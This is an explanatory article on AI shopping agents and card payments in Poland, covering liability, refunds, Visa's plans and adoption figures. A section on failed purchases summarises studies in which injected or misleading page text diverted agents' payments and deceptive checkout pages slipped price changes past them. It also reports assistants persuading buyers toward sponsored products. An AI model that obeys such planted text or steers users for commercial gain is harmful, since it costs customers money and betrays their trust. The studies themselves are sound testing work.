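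A shop that admits agents may still get no visits from them. Mastercard's playbook advises shops that want visits from verified agents to register with the companies that run them. Those companies can choose which shops to include, even if they use an open standard. Shared platforms help because a company that connects its agent to Shopify can reach many small shops at once. Polish sellers on IdoSell would benefit in the same way if IdoSell made such connections, but they would also depend more on its choice of partners.

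Agents could reduce the problem by also searching shops where they cannot pay. If an agent found the novel for 75 złoty at such a shop, it could show the customer the offer with a link to complete the purchase. This would be less convenient for the customer but could save them 14 złoty on the 89-złoty price, and the small shop might still make the sale.

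## When an agent's purchase goes wrong

Even when a registered agent uses the right shop and the buyer approves the purchase with a fingerprint, the parcel may contain the wrong item or never arrive. The main causes leave different evidence, and who bears the loss depends on the cause.

| Cause | How it would show | Who is likely to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands the request | The basket differs from what the customer asked for | The customer, who can usually return the goods |
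| The agent's choice among suitable products is skewed | Often not at all | The customer, who pays more or gets less |
| Text on a web page misleads the agent | An unexpected shop, product or price | The shop if it misled the buyer, otherwise often the customer |
| A thief uses a stolen credential | A payment the customer does not recognise | Usually the bank or the shop |
| The shop does not deliver | No parcel, although the payment went through | The shop, or its acquirer if the shop is bankrupt |

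Banks and shops have long dealt with theft and missing parcels, but they have much less experience with software that makes poor choices. Researchers have mostly studied such choices in simulated shops.

### Misunderstood requests

A request for a present usually combines a goal, such as pleasing a friend who likes fantasy novels, with requirements, such as an English edition for under 100 złoty. Agents seem to be better at serving the goal than at meeting the requirements. *CARTBench* (2026), a shopping-advice test published in November, scored ten models against 1,328 criteria, and all ten did better on the goal. Missed requirements are a problem for a system that relies on the buyer to catch them.

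*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) used a stricter measure on agents built with models that anyone can download. A purchase counted as successful only if the final basket was exactly right, and the agents achieved this in 30 to 57 percent of cases. One model, Gemma4-26B, succeeded in 59 percent of direct purchases but only 27 percent of tasks that needed a little exploration. A bank's or shop's agent might do much better or worse.

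The test also recorded agents that never found the product separately from agents that bought too much. A company handling complaints could use the same distinction. If agents often fail to find a product, the shop's data may be at fault, but an unwanted second copy in the basket suggests the agent made a mistake.

### Skewed choices among suitable products

Even an agent that understands the request may have to choose among several products that satisfy it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock online shop to study what influences this choice. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a customer with no particular wishes. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomly shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and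 review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored". This randomization let them measure the effect of a position or label separately from the quality of the product.

The study analysed the choices with a logit model, which gives each product a score based on its position, labels and other features. The probability that the agent chooses a product is e^score for that product, divided by the sum of e^score for all eight products. If a product with a 10 percent chance gains a label with weight *w*, its new chance is 0.1eʷ / (0.9 + 0.1eʷ). The label "Overall Pick" had a weight of 1.06 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would raise a 10 percent chance to about 24 and 43 percent respectively. A "Sponsored" label would lower it to between 8 and 9 percent for the three models in the study.

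A product's position on the page also had a large effect on whether agents bought it. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner, where it sold 4.5 percent of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved to the top row could roughly double its price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

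In the tests that had a right answer, the newest models made almost no mistakes when the customer named a budget, colour or brand. But when the products differed only in that one had a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 15 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 almost 29 percent.

A seller can take advantage of such habits without lying. The researchers asked a second AI system to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. Sales did not change significantly in three quarters of the cases, but some gains in the rest were large, up to 23.6 percentage points.

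A Microsoft-led team put AI agents on both sides of the sale. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. The customers' agents searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. The researchers measured each customer's benefit as

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is the value to the customer of getting what they want, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not. They set V at twice the average price. If a meal costs $20 on average, the right meal for $18 therefore leaves the customer $22 better off. A $15 meal that lacks a required dish leaves them $15 worse off.

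All the models favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, so being able to search hundreds of shops is not necessarily an advantage. The preference for first offers may matter less in an ordinary online shop, where the agent sees many prices at once and does not have to wait for replies.

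### What changed in the 2026 tests

Newer tests suggest that a product's position now matters less, at least for stronger models. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people do and were less put off by a low rank. Position affected their final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. A company that reduces reasoning effort to save money might therefore make its agent easier to steer.

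*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how large a price difference, as a percentage of the price, would cancel out the advantage of being shown first. At equal prices, every model strongly favoured the product shown first. A difference of at most 3.2 percent cancelled out this advantage for the price-sensitive models, compared with 14 percent for the older GPT-4o mini and more than 80 percent for two models that hardly reacted to price. Allouah and colleagues had found much larger effects, but they used different models and a different page, so progress may explain only part of the gap between the results.

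Agents still differ widely in what they choose. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, listing the hotels in two different orders for each choice. Five small models took the first hotel listed at least 88 percent of the time. The others mostly weighed price against quality, but in very different ways. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393.

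Models from the same company can also make different choices. At a typical rate of $250 a night, the largest GPT-5.4 model behaved as if one extra point on a hotel's ten-point review score was worth $107, while the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, behaved as if it was worth $500. If a bank replaced the larger model with the smaller one in its agent, customers might pay more for hotels without changing their instructions. Allouah and colleagues saw a similar shift when an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

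Some skews may be deliberate, because the company behind an agent can earn money by promoting particular products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied people who chose an e-book using either an AI shopping assistant or an ordinary search page. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that in the study's two experiments, with 2,012 participants, an assistant that actively persuaded people greatly increased the choice of sponsored books. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random. The persuasion did not make participants significantly more willing to swap their book for a dollar, so it is unclear whether it left them worse off.

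A customer can rarely detect any of this from a single receipt. A bank or regulator could, by giving the same agent the same request many times, with the products in a different order each time. If the agent's choice follows the order instead of the price or quality, something is wrong.

### Misleading text and altered prices

An agent may also read text written to mislead it. Bansal and colleagues tested false awards, invented popularity, warnings about competitors and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attacks. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and some attacks diverted all of these models' payments to the dishonest business.

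An agent that resists false claims may still fall for other tricks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested agents on shop pages that raised the price during the purchase or added items to the basket. GPT-5.1 handled pop-ups and banners well but continued to the checkout when the price had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often missed price changes, though it missed added items less often.

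Buyers catch some of these problems when they approve a purchase, but a buyer who sees only the final amount may not know that the product page listed a lower price. Showing both prices on the approval screen would make the change obvious.

If the shop caused the problem, the buyer has a claim against it. Polish law on unfair market practices lets a misled consumer demand compensation, a lower price or, in serious cases, cancellation of the contract. EU law normally judges a misleading practice by its effect on an average consumer, meaning a person, so it is less certain how a court would treat text hidden from people that misled only the agent.

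The case is harder if a stranger planted the text, for example in a product review, because the shop may be innocent and the stranger impossible to find. If the agent was led to a fake shop and the customer approved the payment, the customer was defrauded but may still count as having authorised it. *Unauthorized and fraudulent transactions* (2026), published by a Polish law firm on kglegal.pl, explains that the bank's liability depends on whether the customer authorised the payment.

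### Stolen credentials and unauthorised payments

Customers have the strongest protection when they never consented to a payment at all. Under PSD2 and Poland's Payment Services Act, a payment is authorised only if the payer agreed to it in the way arranged with the bank. If a thief used an agent's stolen signing key to buy a drone, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The customer reports the payment to the bank without delay, and no later than 13 months after it left the account.
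2. The bank returns the money by the end of the next business day. It may hold the money back only if it has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud and notifies the authorities in writing.
3. If the bank disputes the claim, it must show that the payment passed authentication and that no technical fault affected it. A record of the authentication is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented or was grossly negligent.
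4. The customer may have to bear up to €50 (about 212 złoty) of a loss from a stolen card or credential. A customer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can bear the whole loss.

If the bank did not require strong customer authentication, the customer pays nothing unless they acted fraudulently. The exemptions that would let agents buy without a fingerprint therefore move risk from the customer to the payment firms. Under Visa's rules for ordinary online payments, the issuer usually bears the loss from fraud if the buyer passed authentication, and the shop's side usually bears it if there was no authentication.

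PSD2 describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a card's security details next to the card. A bank might accuse a customer of it for typing a full card number into an unknown agent, especially if the card's terms forbid sharing the number. The bank's case would be weaker if the customer used an agent-specific token and the agent company then lost its keys. The bank would have to refund that customer and try to recover the money from the agent company.

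### Polish banks and the consumer authority

Polish customers have not always received these refunds. UOKiK, Poland's competition and consumer authority, opened a case against six banks in 2024. Radio Lublin's *UOKiK wszczął postępowanie wobec sześciu banków* (2024) reports that four returned stolen money late or not at all. The other two, Alior Bank and PKO Bank Polski, gave "conditional refunds", which they could take back after examining the complaint.

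In September 2026, UOKiK announced that Alior Bank, mBank, BNP Paribas and Bank Millennium would have to reconsider complaints they had rejected, according to Money.pl's *UOKiK* (2026). On 4 November, the day after Visa's presentation in Warsaw, Money.pl's *Okradzeni klienci banków odsyłani z kwitkiem. UOKiK reaguje* (2026) reported similar decisions on ING Bank Śląski, Bank Ochrony Środowiska, Nest Bank and Plus Bank. mBank, Bank Millennium, Nest Bank and PKO Bank Polski, four of the five banks in Visa's test, have each faced a UOKiK case over refunds.

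One of the authority's objections is directly relevant to agents. WBJ's *UOKiK requires changes regarding unauthorized payment transactions* (2026) reports that banks had treated successful authentication as proof that the customer had authorised a payment. UOKiK replied that authentication confirms identity, while authorisation requires the customer's conscious consent to a specific payment. (Authorisation here has its legal meaning, the customer's consent, and not the bank's decision to approve a payment.)

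On this view, a valid passkey signature would not end a dispute. If a malicious app showed a false amount, the customer would have authenticated the payment without consenting to the real amount. The bank would need evidence of what the app had shown. The agent's company may hold that evidence, so a bank that allows purchases by agents should arrange access to it before the first complaint.

The Court of Justice of the EU has a Polish case on whether a bank may refuse an immediate refund because it suspects gross negligence. *Will my bank refund me if I fall for a phishing scam* describes a customer who gave her login details to a fraudster. Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court, said in March 2026 that the bank must refund the money first. It could then try to recover the loss from a negligent customer. His opinion does not bind the Court, but under his reading the bank,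 rather than the customer, would have to go to court.

UOKiK (2024) has also told payment firms that they may not shift all responsibility for safe online payments to consumers and must explain the risks fully. A bank offering an agent could therefore tell customers, before they register a card, that the approval screen protects them against a wrong amount but not necessarily against a wrong product. The financial supervisor, KNF, oversees banks but does not decide individual refund claims. A customer whose bank refuses a refund can go to the Financial Ombudsman or to court.

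### When the shop does not deliver

Buying through an agent changes little if the parcel never arrives. Under EU consumer law, a shop must normally deliver within 30 days unless it has agreed another date with the customer. If it misses the deadline, the customer can set a reasonable new one and, if the shop misses that too, cancel and get a refund. The shop also bears the risk of loss in transit, unless the customer arranged a carrier that the shop had not offered.

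If the shop does not respond, the customer can ask the bank for a chargeback. Visa's rules have separate dispute categories for goods that did not arrive, goods that were faulty or not as described, and refunds that the shop owes but has not paid. The bank usually has 120 days to start a dispute, often counted from the expected delivery date. It sends the claim through Visa to the acquirer, and the shop can answer with proof of delivery. If the customer wins, the shop pays. If the shop has gone bankrupt, the acquirer may have to pay instead, which gives PayU a financial reason to be careful about which shops it serves.

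An agent can complicate this by entering the wrong address. If it has a book sent to the customer's old flat, Empik can prove that it delivered to the address in the order, so a dispute over non-delivery will probably fail. The customer then bears the loss from the agent's mistake, unless the agent's provider compensates them.

### When the buyer approved a bad choice

*Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a simulated market, includes an example of a valid payment for the wrong product. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 had to buy a product for no more than $140 with at least 12 months of warranty, putting quality first among those that qualified. It found one for $91 with a quality score of 82 and another for $108 with a score of 96, both with 24-month warranties. The agent bought the $91 product, and the order and payment went through because the purchase met the price and warranty limits.

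If a customer in Poland had approved that purchase with a fingerprint, payment law would almost certainly treat it as authorised, because the customer agreed to a particular sum and shop. The approval would probably pass UOKiK's stricter test too. The customer could argue that a quick tap was not conscious consent, but courts would probably hesitate to accept this, since the same argument could undo many hurried purchases that people make themselves.

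If an agent bought without asking and spent 120 złoty when the customer had set a limit of 100, the customer could argue that they had not consented to the payment. A poor choice for 91 złoty would still be within the limit. PSD2 also lets a customer ask for a refund within eight weeks if a shop charges their card under an agreement that did not state the exact amount and the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected. This could help with a standing order for dog food, but not with purchases like those in the Polish test, where the buyer approved an exact sum.

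For most goods, the simplest remedy is to send them back. A consumer who buys online in the EU has 14 days from delivery to withdraw from the purchase without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, although it can wait until it has received the goods or proof of posting. The customer usually pays the return postage. To return an 89-złoty book in the wrong language, the customer might only have to pay 15 złoty in postage and take the parcel to a locker.

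This right does not cover cakes made to order, perishable food, hotel rooms for particular dates or airline tickets. A customer can also lose it by agreeing to an immediate e-book download. A company buying for its business generally has no such right. Agents should therefore ask for more careful approval before buying anything the customer cannot return, even if it is cheap.

A customer who cannot return the product can try to claim against the shop. A book that matches its listing is not faulty just because the agent misunderstood the request. Polish civil law allows a buyer to get out of a contract made by mistake, but only if the mistake was significant and the seller caused it, knew about it or could easily have noticed it. If an independent agent ordered a Polish translation, Empik would have no reason to suspect that the customer wanted the English original.

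The answer could be different if Empik ran the agent. The customer would have told the shop's own software that the book had to be in English, and the software would still have offered a translation. The customer could then argue that the shop caused the mistake, or that it sold a book unsuited to a purpose it knew about. If the first Polish agents come from shops, as Oleksy expects, customers will have a stronger claim than they would with an independent agent.

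A customer's claim against the provider of an independent agent depends mainly on their contract. EU rules on digital services require a service to match its description and do what customers can reasonably expect, and they can apply even if the customer pays with personal data instead of money. An agent advertised as following instructions arguably fails this standard if the customer asks for the "English original" and it ignores that. A breach is harder to prove if the customer asked for "a good book". A provider may try to exclude liability in its terms, but Polish courts can disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts.

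The EU's new product liability rules will not help much with a disappointing purchase. They cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but the compensation is for injury, damaged property and lost data.

The amount of the loss is another obstacle. In the simulated purchase, the customer paid $17 less and received a product that scored 14 points lower. A court would have to decide how much money the lost quality was worth, and most people would not sue for that amount.

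The bank that issued the card is least responsible, because it carried out a payment that the customer approved. But if the agent was in the bank's own app, the bank also provides the agent, so the customer could complain about the shopping service even if the payment was in order. Banks should separate the two kinds of complaint from the start, since staff who look only for an unauthorised payment will reject valid complaints about the agent.

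All these claims depend on records of the original request, the basket shown for approval and the shop's description at that moment. For small losses, a voluntary promise from the provider might be more useful than a legal claim. The provider could offer to pay the return postage whenever the order clearly differs from the recorded request.

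## How much agents buy, and who wants them to

Whether a provider can afford the return postage on wrong orders depends on how many purchases its agent makes. So far, only rough estimates of how much agents buy are public, and most people quoting them sell payment services.

### What Visa told investors

When Visa discussed its annual results with investors on 27 October 2026, a week before the Warsaw presentation, it said nearly 50 AI partners were live on its systems and it expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). The companies working with Visa on purchases by AI agents include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe.

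Chief executive Ryan McInerney was much more cautious about the payments themselves. He said that over the next four quarters "it all remains very small" next to the rest of Visa's business (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa's financial year ends on 30 September, so his remark covers the period up to September 2027. Oleksy expects the first Polish services during 2027, so many of them would start while Visa still expects the business to be very small.

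Visa processed 281 billion transactions in the year and did not say how many came from agents. Even 100 million agent payments would be less than 0.04 percent of that total, or about three hours of Visa's normal traffic.

The number of partners is a poor substitute for the missing figure, because a company that has connected its software to Visa might have a dozen paying users or a million. Visa has no urgent need for agents' payments. Its revenue rose 13 percent to $12.14 billion in the last quarter of the year, which the company attributed to growth in payment volumes, transactions and cross-border business, according to Morningstar's *Visa Reports Higher 4Q Profit on Payment Volumes, Transactions Growth* (2026).

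Less than a year earlier, in December 2025, Visa had made a bolder prediction that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. When it made that prediction, its partners had completed "hundreds" of such transactions, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Visa and Partners Complete AI Transactions, Setting Stage for Mainstream Adoption*.

That forecast could still come true without contradicting McInerney. If five million people each made ten purchases through agents in a year, the total of 50 million would be less than 0.02 percent of Visa's transactions. However, McInerney also said in October that it was still very early in terms of the number of consumers, which suggests that Visa was not yet seeing millions of people use agents to buy things. In September he had said that consumers use AI to shop but do not yet let autonomous agents control payments,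 according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

On Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in July, McInerney compared agentic commerce with online shopping, mobile shopping, tokens and contactless cards. He said that in each case companies first set standards and launched products, then early users arrived, and eventually the method became common. He called the timing "tough to predict" but described agentic commerce as "a when, not an if".

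McInerney's comparison is weaker than it sounds because all the examples succeeded. Shopping by voice, which technology companies promoted heavily in the late 2010s, also had products and early users, but it never became a common way to pay. Tokens, which now account for nearly 60 percent of Visa's online transactions, are a particularly poor guide because shoppers did not have to change anything they did. To use an agent, people have to give up part of a decision they are used to making themselves.

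McInerney expects trust to determine how fast people adopt agents. Oliver Jenkyn, Visa's group president, has also pointed to a technical obstacle, because the web was made for humans. He expects agents to shop for consumers in the "near-to-medium term", according to Payment Expert (2026).

### Why Visa expects businesses to go first

Hobart-Williams says Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first commercially important uses of agents. PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale* describes the other card networks as looking for particular areas where automation could produce more transactions. Like Visa, they are not predicting an immediate change in how consumers pay.

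Businesses still do a lot of this work by hand. Visa's Jack Forestell told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that adding suppliers, requesting purchases, invoicing, paying and reconciling accounts are all "still painful". Visa has an interest in making this work easier, since companies pay many invoices by bank transfer, from which a card network earns nothing.

In an invented example of what an agent could do, a café in Warsaw orders 40 kilograms of coffee from its usual supplier at 60 złoty a kilogram, including tax. The supplier delivers 38 kilograms but invoices the café for all 40.

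1. **Receipt.** The agent reads the supplier's name, the items, the total of 2,400 złoty and the due date.
2. **Matching.** It compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, a check that accountants call a three-way match. The order and the invoice agree, but the delivery note is two kilograms short. The agent asks the supplier for a correction, and a new invoice arrives for 2,280 złoty.
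3. **Approval.** The café's owner has set a rule that the agent may pay known suppliers up to 3,000 złoty if all three documents agree. Anything else goes to the owner.
4. **Payment.** The agent obtains a single-use virtual card with a limit of 2,280 złoty and gives the number to the supplier, who charges it. The bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment as usual.
5. **Reconciliation.** The agent records the card payment against the invoice, so that the accountant can see that the café has paid.

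McInerney has described the same idea, in which agents take payment details from invoices and contracts and approve them without human input. Virtual cards suit this well, according to the Miami Herald's *Visa CEO touts AI 'agentic commerce' to expand Visa's business*.

The task suits software because the owner made the difficult choices, of coffee, supplier and price, before the invoice arrived. The agent only has to check whether three documents agree, and the answer is usually clear. An agent choosing a book as a present for a friend who likes fantasy novels has no document to check its choice against.

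Buying from known suppliers also reduces the danger from strangers, because the café's agent can refuse any invoice from a company not on its list. A consumer's agent may visit a shop it has never seen and read whatever is on the page. But criminals also send fake invoices in the names of real suppliers, often with new payment details. A sensible rule would send every change of payment details to a person, who could telephone the supplier.

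Setting up the rules is worth the effort when the same task comes up repeatedly. Suppose 320 of the 400 invoices a company receives each month match exactly. Its staff could leave those to the agent and spend their time on the other 80. A shopper who buys one present saves a few minutes, but has to write new instructions for the next friend's present.

The EU's exemption for business payment systems may also spare a company a fingerprint for each invoice.

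### Where the case for business payments is weaker

Accounting software has matched invoices with orders by fixed rules for decades. Poland's national electronic invoicing system, KSeF, also gives companies their invoices as structured data, so software does not have to interpret a scanned page. AI is therefore most useful for the exceptions that fixed rules are least likely to handle, such as the two missing kilograms of coffee, where somebody has to read a delivery note and write to the supplier.

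An agent that pays invoices does not have to use cards, and one that compares costs could well choose a bank transfer. If the supplier's card fee were 1.5 percent, the café's payment would cost the supplier about 34 złoty, while a transfer might cost less than one. The EU's caps on interchange fees do not cover business cards, so these fees can be higher than those on consumer cards. The supplier may still accept a card to get paid sooner, or the café may want to use a credit card because it gives the café several extra weeks to pay.

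Polish tax law further limits businesses' use of cards. For certain goods and services, including many electronics and building services, a business must pay invoices above 15,000 złoty through a special bank transfer that sends the VAT to a separate account. An agent could start such a transfer, but it would not go through Visa's card network.

The service has real customers, although Visa has given few details of how much they use it. Forestell gave the example of Ramp, an American company that manages business spending. Ramp was also one of four companies making consumer and business purchases in closed US pilots, according to Digital Transactions. PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Earnings* (2026) reports that by November 2026, the card networks' services for paying invoices ranged from pilots to products that any customer could buy. The availability of these products is little indication of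 how many companies have bought them.

Visa's commercial payments grew 13 percent in the quarter to June 2026, against 10 percent for all payments. That growth doesn't measure how much agents buy either, because commercial payments include fuel cards, business travel and much else that doesn't need an agent.

### Tiny payments between programs

The best public counts come from systems in which programs pay one another for data or computing. Visa gives figures for two of them, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol, which Visa's experimental wallet uses.

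| System | Period | Payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | From May 2025 | 109.6 million | About $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Machine Payments Protocol | First few weeks, from mid-March 2026 | About 115,000 | About $25,000 | 22 cents |

The averages in the table are the value divided by the number of payments. Visa describes the average payment on both systems as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals contradict this. Visa may mean that a typical payment is that small and that a few larger ones raise the average.

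x402 has handled more than 100 million payments, so it clearly has regular use, although the count does not show how many separate customers or agents made them. The total value of these payments is negligible compared with Visa's volume, which was more than $4 trillion in the quarter to June 2026, or about $15 million every half minute.

These figures also provide almost no evidence of whether people want agents to buy books or drones, because a program that pays 14 cents for a piece of data does not have to choose between editions or arrange a delivery. Visa's more immediate problem is that a fixed card fee could exceed the payment, which helps explain why it has tried a stablecoin for such purchases.

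### The 0.4 percent estimate

In July 2026, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents were involved in 0.4 percent of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2 percent by value, according to Hobart-Williams. Together, the two percentages show how large an agent's average purchase was. If N is the number of all online purchases and V is their total value, then

average agent purchase = 0.002V / 0.004N = 0.5 × V/N

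The average purchase by an agent was half the size of the average for all online purchases.

Both figures are rounded, so the 0.4 percent could be anything from 0.35 to 0.45, and the 0.2 percent anything from 0.15 to 0.25. The average agent purchase could therefore be between a third and about seven tenths of the usual size.

One likely reason is that people may try an agent on something cheap before they trust it with a washing machine. Another is that an agent can split an order. Forestell told Digital Commerce 360 that an agent will divide a purchase into "as many little purchases as it needs to" in order to find the best products and prices. Someone who would have bought five books from Empik for 400 złoty might end up with four orders averaging 95 złoty, making more purchases but spending 20 złoty less.

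The estimate may also include purchases that agents didn't pay for. It uses the term "agent-mediated", which could cover a customer who asks an assistant for advice, follows a link and pays the shop as usual. A rough calculation suggests that it probably does. If a third of Visa's 281 billion transactions were online purchases and agents started 0.4 percent of those, that would be about 375 million payments a year, or more than a million a day, which is hard to reconcile with McInerney's remarks about how few consumers do this.

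A Polish shop should therefore treat 0.4 percent as a high estimate of the share of its orders that agents might place and pay for. That would be 40 orders a month for a shop with 10,000. Those orders could justify a few days of work on product data, which also helps other customers, but probably not an expensive new checkout.

### Why forecasts for 2030 differ so much

Analysts disagree widely about how much agentic commerce will be worth by 2030. In 2025, the consultancy McKinsey forecast $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide, while the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that agents would account for $190 billion to $385 billion.

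The upper estimates in these two forecasts differ by a factor of at least 13, partly because Morgan Stanley's covers only online shopping in the United States. McKinsey's figure for American retail was up to $1 trillion, less than three times Morgan Stanley's upper estimate.

Most of the remaining difference could come from what each forecaster counts. McKinsey wrote of revenue that agents "orchestrate", a broad term that need not mean the agent makes the payment. Two forecasters who expect shoppers to do exactly the same things could publish totals that differ by a factor of 20. As an invented example, suppose people spend $8 trillion online in 2030, use AI at some point for half of it, and have agents pay for 5% of that half. A forecaster who counts every purchase involving AI gets $4 trillion, while one who counts only payments made by agents gets $200 billion.

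Boston Consulting Group suggested in September 2025 that AI shopping could reach a quarter of online spending within several years, according to EMARKETER's *Visa’s agentic commerce hub positions the network as an agentic middle man*. Starting from 0.2 percent, the share would have to grow 125-fold, which over four years means more than tripling every year. Even reaching 2.5 percent in four years would require the share to almost double annually.

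By comparison, the share of tokens in Visa's online transactions grew by about 54 percent a year between 2019 and 2025. New technologies often grow faster when they are very small, so a few years of tripling is possible. But a bank that uses a forecast of a quarter of all spending to justify an investment should check whether the number refers to AI advice or to payments on its own cards. The use of AI advice could grow enormously without bringing the bank any more transactions.

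### What Polish shoppers told Visa

The most encouraging figures for Poland come from a survey for Visa Consulting & Analytics, Visa's consulting business, which found that 5.7 million people there might use a shopping agent. Press accounts differ in how strongly they state this. Rzeczpospolita writes that as many as 5.7 million "could be interested", while iMagazine writes that they expressed an initial willingness to use one.

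The survey classed 3.5 million of them as "potential pioneers". According to iMagazine, these people are open to new things and regularly use at least two AI tools a month. They seem likely to try an agent, but they could qualify without ever having let software buy anything.

Fifty-three percent of respondents would consider using an agent to buy electronics, and 47 percent would value creative suggestions suited to a person's needs, such as ideas for presents. A third saw a use for agents in more complicated purchases, such as planning a trip. The main attraction was saving time, which 63 percent hoped to do.

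These are mostly purchases in which choosing takes longer than paying. Comparing 30 laptops may take an evening, but entering a card number takes a minute, or less if the shop has the card saved. Shoppers could get most of the benefit from an assistant that recommends a laptop and lets them pay themselves. The answers support McInerney's remark that people use AI to shop but do not yet let it pay.

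According to iMagazine, the shoppers in the survey want help with buying electronics and presents rather than with everyday repetitive purchases. These are the purchases where the agent needs the most judgement and where an expensive mistake is easier to make. By contrast, the case for business payments is that invoices suit an agent because they are repetitive and easy to check.

Respondents' two main fears were a purchase without their consent (62 percent) and the theft of personal data, including payment details (57 percent). Approving each payment addresses the first fear, and tokens help with stolen card numbers, but neither protects other personal data the agent holds, such as a home address or a list of presents for relatives. Rzeczpospolita reports that respondents might trust agents more if reliable institutions could verify the transactions and refunds were guaranteed. American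 Express has already promised to protect purchases made by agents registered with it.

The press reports don't give the number of respondents or the exact questions. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, the usual margin of error on the 62 percent would be about three percentage points, which would not matter much to a bank. The wording could matter far more, because people may answer "would you like help choosing electronics?" very differently from "would you let software spend 4,000 złoty from your account?"

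### Interest and behaviour

Other surveys show how sharply the answers change when the question moves from advice to money.

| Source | Help with shopping | Buying or paying |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent AI zrobi zakupy za klienta* | 85 percent are open to AI's help in finding the best offer | 9 percent would let it buy alone under rules set beforehand |
| Visa's US surveys | 47 percent of shoppers use AI for at least one shopping task | 23 percent of consumers trust generative AI to handle payments |

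The two American figures come from separate surveys, published in December 2025 and September 2026, so they can be compared only roughly. The two figures from the Polish article are easier to compare. About nine times as many people would accept an agent's help with finding an offer as would let it buy alone. The 9 percent who would let it buy alone were agreeing to more autonomy than agents had in the Polish test, so more people might agree to an agent that has to ask before it pays.

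The American survey of trust also shows how a question can favour the company that pays for it. The market research firm Harris Poll asked the questions for Visa in late May. Only 23 percent of respondents trusted generative AI to handle payments, but 61 percent said they would trust Visa to handle transactions by agents, according to Visa (2026). The second question names a company whose name is on many people's cards, so the higher figure shows that people recognise and trust the Visa brand, not that they would give an agent their card.

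Evidence that people use AI for advice is easier to find. Visa's presentation in Warsaw included some results from Deloitte's data on 7,512 Europeans who already use AI while shopping. Of these, 57 percent said AI tools helped them compare offers, and 52 percent said Google did. For the final decision, 32 percent named AI and 26 percent named search engines. Because everyone in the sample already used AI to shop, the figures don't show how many Europeans do so, and they don't cover payment.

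A better measure for Polish banks would be whether customers use an agent again after their first purchase. People might try one once because it is new or the bank offers them 20 złoty. If a bank gave 10,000 customers access to an agent and 1,000 used it in the first month, the bank would learn more by counting how many of those 1,000 came back in the third month than by asking the other 9,000 whether they found the idea interesting.

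### What small online sellers hope for

In the same survey for Visa, 60 percent of small and medium-sized Polish online sellers found the idea of agents attractive. The benefits they named most often were higher sales and automated selling.

Not all shops can get the higher sales. Unless agents persuade people to spend more in total, an extra order at one shop will often mean one fewer at another. A shop with clear product data may gain at first, then lose the advantage as more competitors have it too. Automation is a more dependable benefit, but a small shop's website already takes orders automatically at night.

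A quarter of the sellers feared that the largest companies would monopolise the market, and 21 percent feared losing direct contact with customers and access to customer data. Hałas considers both fears rational. Even a seller that receives orders from agents may know less about the buyer than the agent's company does. For example, the shop would learn where to send a fantasy novel, while the agent's company would know that it was a present and which books the buyer rejected.

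Fewer sellers have these fears than are interested in agents, but a seller can be both interested and afraid. A shop might join because it expects its competitors to, even if it would prefer that nobody used agents. So the 60 percent figure doesn't show support for every kind of agent. An agent on the shop's own website, the kind Oleksy expects first, would keep the customer in direct contact with the seller, while a general shopping agent would put another company between them.

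Visa's consulting business advises banks and shops, so it benefits if they decide they need to prepare for agents. That does not make Visa's survey false, and Visa published respondents' fears as well as their interest. But no independent survey of Polish shoppers with a published method appears to have confirmed the headline figure of 5.7 million.

### Why banks may doubt the returns

Interia Biznes reports scepticism among banks about high costs and unspectacular results, which makes sense given how little a bank earns on each purchase. EU law caps the interchange fee on a consumer debit card at 0.2 percent, so the bank that issued the card receives at most 0.20 złoty on a 100-złoty book, whether a person or an agent buys it.

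If the customer would have bought the same book with the same card anyway, the bank earns nothing extra. It gains only if the customer buys more, or switches to its card from another bank's card or another way of paying.

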